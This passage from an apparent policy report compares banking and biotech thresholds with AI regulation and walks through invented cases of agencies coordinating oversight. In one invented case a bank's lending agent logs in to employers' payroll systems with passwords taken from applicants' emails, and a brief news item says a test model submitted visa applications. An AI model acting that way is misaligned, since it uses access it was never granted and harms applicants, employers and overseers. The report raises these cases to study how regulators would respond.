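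Nearly five years passed between the FDA's environmental finding and the first release, partly because responsibility moved to another agency. Oxitec had to satisfy a second regulator under a different law, and the agencies took until 2017 to settle which of them was responsible, which they could have done before the first review began. Residents near the planned site had also voted against the trial in November 2016, and Oxitec chose to switch strains.

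Other products fell outside the framework altogether. The Department of Agriculture's authority depended largely on whether a plant was a pest or contained material from one. In 2011 it decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant lawn grass from Scotts, because the company had used no such material. The test did not cover whether the grass might spread and become a troublesome weed. Scotts had used an ordinary engineering choice to leave the regulated category, much as an AI developer could use distillation to stay below a compute threshold.

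### What carries over to AI

A dividing line works better when a competent supervisor already covers what falls below it. Every small bank in the euro area has a licence, files regular accounts and has a national supervisor who can inspect it, which lets the ECB concentrate on 112 banks. A frontier AI body would have no comparable network below it. A start-up needs no licence to train a mid-sized model, and outside the EU it may never have to tell any regulator that the model exists. Copying the ECB's division of work without the licensing, reporting and national supervision of smaller banks would produce a very different system.

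The banking record also supports combining several criteria. The ECB considers national importance as well as size, and the older American rules included foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank's most dangerous feature, its dependence on large uninsured deposits from one industry, did not show up in its total assets. A model's danger is far harder to measure than a bank's assets. Accountants check a bank's balance sheet every year under detailed rules, but there is no accepted unit for how much a model helps someone grow a pathogen. Training compute used alone therefore deserves even less trust than total assets.

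Some of banking's lessons about timing need adjusting for AI. Silicon Valley Bank became more dangerous as it grew towards the threshold, so supervisors could have increased their attention gradually. An AI model does not grow this way after release, and its developer may cross a threshold in a single training run. Phase-in periods of two or three years, already too slow for a fast-growing bank, would last through several generations of models. AI thresholds may also need to move in either direction over time, unlike bank thresholds, which mainly need to rise.

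The most serious weakness in the comparison with banks is that AI models can be copied. A bank has one licence, one set of accounts and a known address, and California's regulator could close Silicon Valley Bank in a morning. No regulator can withdraw an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. An engineered organism is a closer match because it can reproduce outside its maker's control, which is why regulators review a release in advance. The match is still loose, because a downloaded model lasts as long as anyone keeps the file, while Oxitec designed its mosquitoes to disappear from the wild once releases stop.

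Governments can also repair much of the damage from a bank failure with money. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, federal officials promised that all its depositors would get their money back, including deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. They could likewise repay people whose accounts a chatbot had emptied through fraud, but repayment wouldn't undo an infection from a pathogen that a model had helped someone make.

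## How a case passes from one body to another

When several bodies share responsibility, some cases reach the wrong one first and others belong to two at once, as Oxitec's mosquitoes did. AI makes this more likely because the same model can be used in a hospital tool, a bank's website and a cyberattack. Governments have six main tools for sending a case, or the knowledge needed to settle it, to a body that can act.

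### Six tools of coordination

A lead-body rule sets in advance which body takes charge of a case. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. The June 2026 House draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead body for the draft's safety rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the bodies CAISI would have worked with, including the departments of Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the White House science office and parts of the intelligence community. The list allows for others "as appropriate" but names no regulator of medicines, banks or consumer products.

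A body with a duty to consult must ask for another's view before acting, but still makes the decision itself. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security. British organisations, including companies, must similarly consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, about some high-risk uses of personal data. But William Malcolm, an ICO director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the ICO has "no veto as such". Consultation lets an expert see a plan early, but does little to stop a body or company that is determined to go ahead.

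Officials may also need legal permission to share confidential information, since developers hand over trade secrets on the understanding that they will not be passed on. The June House draft would have let state attorneys general opt in to receiving all the non-public information from audits and disclosures. CAISI addresses the problem by getting developers' consent through voluntary agreements. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU's AI Office, recommends regular exchanges about incidents but separate work where confidentiality requires it.

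Referral means passing a report to whoever has the power to deal with it. In the EU, a national authority can refer a suspected violation to the AI Office, though it may wait four months for an answer. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Visa officials also needed to know about that, so the system will have to forward reports as well as collect them.

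On a shared technical team, specialists from several bodies work on the same tests. CAISI's predecessor set up one such team, the TRAINS Taskforce, in November 2024. Its members design evaluations and assess risks together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Neither the founding list nor the one in the House draft includes a product or financial regulator.

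Joint guidance is the easiest tool to use because nobody gives up any authority. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published advice on adopting AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Guidance can stop regulators from contradicting one another in public, but it gives them no power to make a developer repair a model.

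### What cooperation has looked like in practice

Britain's main standing arrangement is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which since 2020 has brought together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. In March 2026 it published a paper on AI agents. Digital Watch Observatory's *The future of agentic AI* explains that an agent working across several platforms can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, and that it exposes gaps between them. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* notes that the DRCF paper does not set policy. The DRCF (2026) plans a review of the regulatory measures for managing AI risks and a shared research programme.

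This helps four regulators reach the same view, but it gives no one the authority to settle their disagreements. When the forum was new, a House of Lords committee wanted it to have an independent chair who would resolve conflicts and answer to Parliament, according to the law firm Wiggin. The forum also has only four members, which do not include the medicines regulator, AISI or the equality regulator, though the equality regulator has joined it for a one-off project on fairness in AI. The American taskforce connects AI testers with security agencies, and the British forum connects regulators of markets and services with one another. A case involving a faulty model inside a hospital product needs a link between AI testers and regulators.

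Such a link can form quickly when the danger is obvious. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" (City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*). Within days the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Bank put the model on the agenda of a group where officials and financial firms discuss resilience (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms to prepare to fix more software flaws, and faster, and to watch for weaknesses in suppliers' products and open-source software. They referred firms to the cyber centre for technical advice and added no new requirements.

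No statute required AISI to test the model. It helped that Anthropic cooperated and that everyone involved wanted the banks to be safe. Nobody had to order Anthropic to do anything, so the episode is little evidence of how the same bodies would manage if it refused.

The euro area had more trouble with the same model. European Central Bank supervisors could demand repair plans and simulated attacks from banks, but they could not give the banks access to Mythos (ActuIA's *The ECB Calls Its Banks on Mythos*). Theurer, a Bundesbank supervisor, wanted the European Commission and governments to formally request access from Anthropic or the United States (The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)). When the European Parliament arranged a session on the model for 6 May, Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic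 For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*). The AI Office has since gained the power to demand access to models for testing, but bank supervisors would still have to get the findings from that office.

### Three invented cases

The three cases below are invented. Each goes through three designs:

- **Frontier-only body:** it has legal powers over developers of models above a fixed compute threshold and cannot call in others. Existing regulators handle everything else.
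- **Existing regulators alone:** no body supervises models as such.
- **The EU's graded scheme:** the AI Office supervises models and national authorities supervise most products. The delayed high-risk rules have started.

A software firm builds a hospital triage tool on a mid-sized open-weight model from another company. The tool gives some women with heart attacks too low a priority, because the model tends to misclassify their symptoms as anxiety. An insurer's telephone advice line, built on the same model, makes the same mistake.

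Doctors will probably notice the fault first. Under every design, the medical regulator can make the firm correct or withdraw the tool, and the firm can retrain its own copy because it has the weights. But the medical regulator has no reason to look at an insurer's advice line that uses the same model, and the insurer's regulator may blame the bad advice on poor staff training. A frontier-only body would not change this unless it lends the medical regulator an engineer who thinks to ask what else runs on the model.

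Under the EU scheme, the AI Office is a natural place to collect both complaints, but it might not be able to order the developer to fix the model. This is because the developer has few duties, and releasing an open-source model that misreads symptoms may not breach any of them.

A bank uses an agent to decide on small loans, and the agent runs on a frontier model that the bank rents from the developer. After an update to the model, the agent turns down more applicants from one ethnic group. It also starts logging in to employers' payroll systems with passwords it finds in applicants' emails.

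Several regulators have a role in this case, and their orders can conflict. Suppose the frontier body learns of the logins and orders the developer to withdraw the new version at once. The financial regulator reasonably requires the bank to test any replacement for eight weeks before lending with it. The bank must now run an untested model, disobey a regulator or stop making loans. If the frontier body's remit covers only catastrophic risks, it may have no power over the logins, and its specialists can only advise.

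Existing regulators can give conflicting orders even without a frontier body. The financial regulator might tell the bank to keep every record of what the agent did, while the data protection authority tells it to delete the payroll data. These regulators may have more reach than one would expect, though. The ICO was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after recent security incidents, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Malcolm told MPs and peers that new powers would let the ICO demand technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. An inquiry into payroll data could therefore reach the developer, but an order about personal data would not necessarily stop the agent from using other people's passwords.

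In the EU, the AI Office could act against the developer and national authorities against the bank. If the bank is large, the European Central Bank could also be involved. *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, written soon after the Act was agreed, reported fears that regulators would fight over jurisdiction, because the central bank already supervised how banks use models.

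A company with twelve employees trains a small model on the outputs of a leading chatbot and sells it as a tool for checking code. A customer discovers that the tool can turn newly published security fixes into working attacks. The company plans to publish the model's weights in three weeks.

A frontier body's experts could confirm the danger within days if someone brought them the model, but they could only ask for a delay, not order one. A small company with a reputation to build might well agree. If there were only existing regulators, a cybersecurity agency could also ask for a delay and warn likely targets, though it might have nobody able to test the model properly. Police could pursue the attacker after an attack.

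The AI Office could demand documents if the model is general enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission would have under three weeks to try to designate it as a systemic risk, and the designation would be as open to challenge as it would be for the model that gives out pathogen instructions. An urgent order requires evidence of a breach, so a company that had neglected to write a copyright policy might be easier to stop than one whose paperwork was complete.

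| Case | Design | Who can see the problem | Who can order a change, and against whom | What falls between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool | Frontier-only body | Hospital, medical regulator | Medical regulator, against the software firm | The original model and the insurer's advice line |
| Hospital tool | Existing regulators | Hospital, medical regulator | Medical regulator, against the software firm | The same two things |
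| Hospital tool | EU scheme | Hospital, national authority, AI Office if someone tells it | National authority, against the firm; AI Office, against the developer if it broke a duty | Repair of the original model |
| Lending agent | Frontier-only body | The bank's regulators see the loans; the frontier body sees the model | The bank's regulators, against the bank; the frontier body, against the developer if the risk is within its remit | The order in which the bank should obey them |
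| Lending agent | Existing regulators | The bank's regulators, with little view of the model | The bank's regulators, against the bank; data protection authority, against either company over personal data | Repair of the model |
| Lending agent | EU scheme | National authorities, the central bank, AI Office | National authorities and the central bank, against the bank; AI Office, against the developer | Agreement on who goes first |
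| Distilled model | Frontier-only body | Customers, and the body's experts if someone shows them | Nobody, before a crime | The decision to publish |
| Distilled model | Existing regulators | Customers, cybersecurity agency if told | Nobody, before a crime | Testing and the decision to publish |
| Distilled model | EU scheme | Customers, AI Office if it asks | AI Office, against the company for a breach or after designation | The weeks before it can act |

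### When no one is responsible

No supervisor has the power to stop the distilled model's release under two of the designs, and it is doubtful whether one does under the third. Officials working within their own remits do not always notice such gaps. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what none of the regulators covered, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze could not immediately think of anything, then said that some new activities of chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within online safety law.

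In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single statutory AI regulator to act as the central point of contact for concerns. As Rijo describes the plan, some high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator. Breeze hoped such a body would delegate to Ofcom on matters within Ofcom's expertise. The government's response was due by 14 November 2026 and had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

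A central contact point would cut the number of arrangements needed between the DRCF's four members, the equality and medicines regulators and AISI from 21, one for each pair, to seven. But a centre that only forwards emails would not have helped with the distilled model. It needs a rule that someone must accept each case within, say, five working days, and that the centre keeps any case nobody accepts. However, existing regulators may then learn to leave difficult cases with the centre, and after a disaster each body can say that it thought another was dealing with it.

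A central record of incidents would help too. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the responsible department had no up-to-date picture of AI incidents and that reports to individual regulators would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI. It suggested starting with the government's own use of AI in public services. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) calls for a compulsory regime for national security threats from models already in use. Such a regime would probably not cover the hospital tool, although someone needs to be able to compare two reports about the same model.

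*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates to draw them into the system voluntarily. This would cost little and might well have brought in the twelve-person company before it set a release date, but it would not attract a developer who suspects that the result will be bad.

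### When two bodies give conflicting orders

A rule that gives one body the lead would settle the lending case, but either choice has a drawback. If the frontier body leads, someone who knows little about banking decides whether thousands of people can get a loan this month. If the financial regulator leads, a model that breaks into payroll systems may stay in use for eight weeks, at this bank and at every other customer of the developer.

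A narrower rule seems better. Before a body orders a developer to withdraw a model, it should tell the regulators of essential services that depend on the model and give them a short, fixed time to object, perhaps 48 hours. The bank's regulator could use that time to approve a temporary return to the previous version. In an emergency, the body could order the withdrawal first and tell the regulators immediately afterward. But even a 48-hour delay gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm, and every extra person who knows about a flaw before it is repaired could leak it.

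### When one body has the knowledge and another the power

The frontier body may understand the lending agent's model but have no power to instruct the bank, while the financial regulator can instruct the bank but may not understand the model. Merging the two roles would solve this, but the Tony Blair Institute opposed doing so for AISI, to protect AISI's status as a trusted technical body. Sharing information with the regulator carries a smaller version of the same risk, since developers will tell AISI less if everything they say can be used for enforcement.

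A reasonable compromise is for the frontier body to share its conclusions more freely than its evidence. A bank supervisor needs to know that a model can break into systems like its banks', how sure the testers are and how long the banks have to prepare. It seldom needs the model, the test questions or the developer's secrets. If the supervisor later wants to punish someone, it can use its own powers to collect proof. Collecting proof separately is slower, and a company could use the time to alter its records, but it gives a developer less reason to refuse the testers access.

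Secrecy on security grounds is harder to work around. The national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce can still learn from one another, but a state insurance regulator or hospital that depended on the public reports has no such channel, and its staff are unlikely to have security clearance. Giving a few people at each product regulator clearance would cost far less than building a second testing team, but they would have to warn companies about dangers they could not fully explain.

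None of this helps if the company with the knowledge can shift liability by contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find a fault or prevent the harm. The software firm behind the hospital tool could have to pay for a defect it had no practical way of detecting.

### When a model loses its supervisor

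Suppose the bank's agent runs on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, above a threshold of 10^26. The developer repairs the model, and the bank keeps the repaired version for years because testing a new one is expensive. Then the legislature raises the threshold to 10^27. The frontier body closes its file, and the developer no longer has to report incidents. The agent still decides the same loans, but the financial regulator never received those reports and may not know they have stopped.

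A model can lose its supervisor by dropping below the frontier threshold mainly in frontier-only designs. In the EU, a model that left the systemic-risk class would lose its heavier duties, but the AI Office would still supervise it. Where existing regulators act alone, no body supervises models in the first place. The risk is greatest when the threshold rises automatically with the leading models, because a model can then drop below it without any vote or announcement.

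A legislature could require the frontier body to hand its file on a model to a named regulator before it stops overseeing that model. The file would include past incidents, known weaknesses and a list of the important services that use the model. The lending agent's file would naturally go to the financial regulator, but a general chatbot has no obvious recipient, so the frontier body would have to remain responsible for it, at least for incident reports. If the body took on 20 such models a year and kept each for five years, it would eventually be responsible for 100 at a time. It could leave nearly all of them alone until a report arrived, but a legislature that raised the threshold for frontier oversight to save money would probably save less than it hoped.
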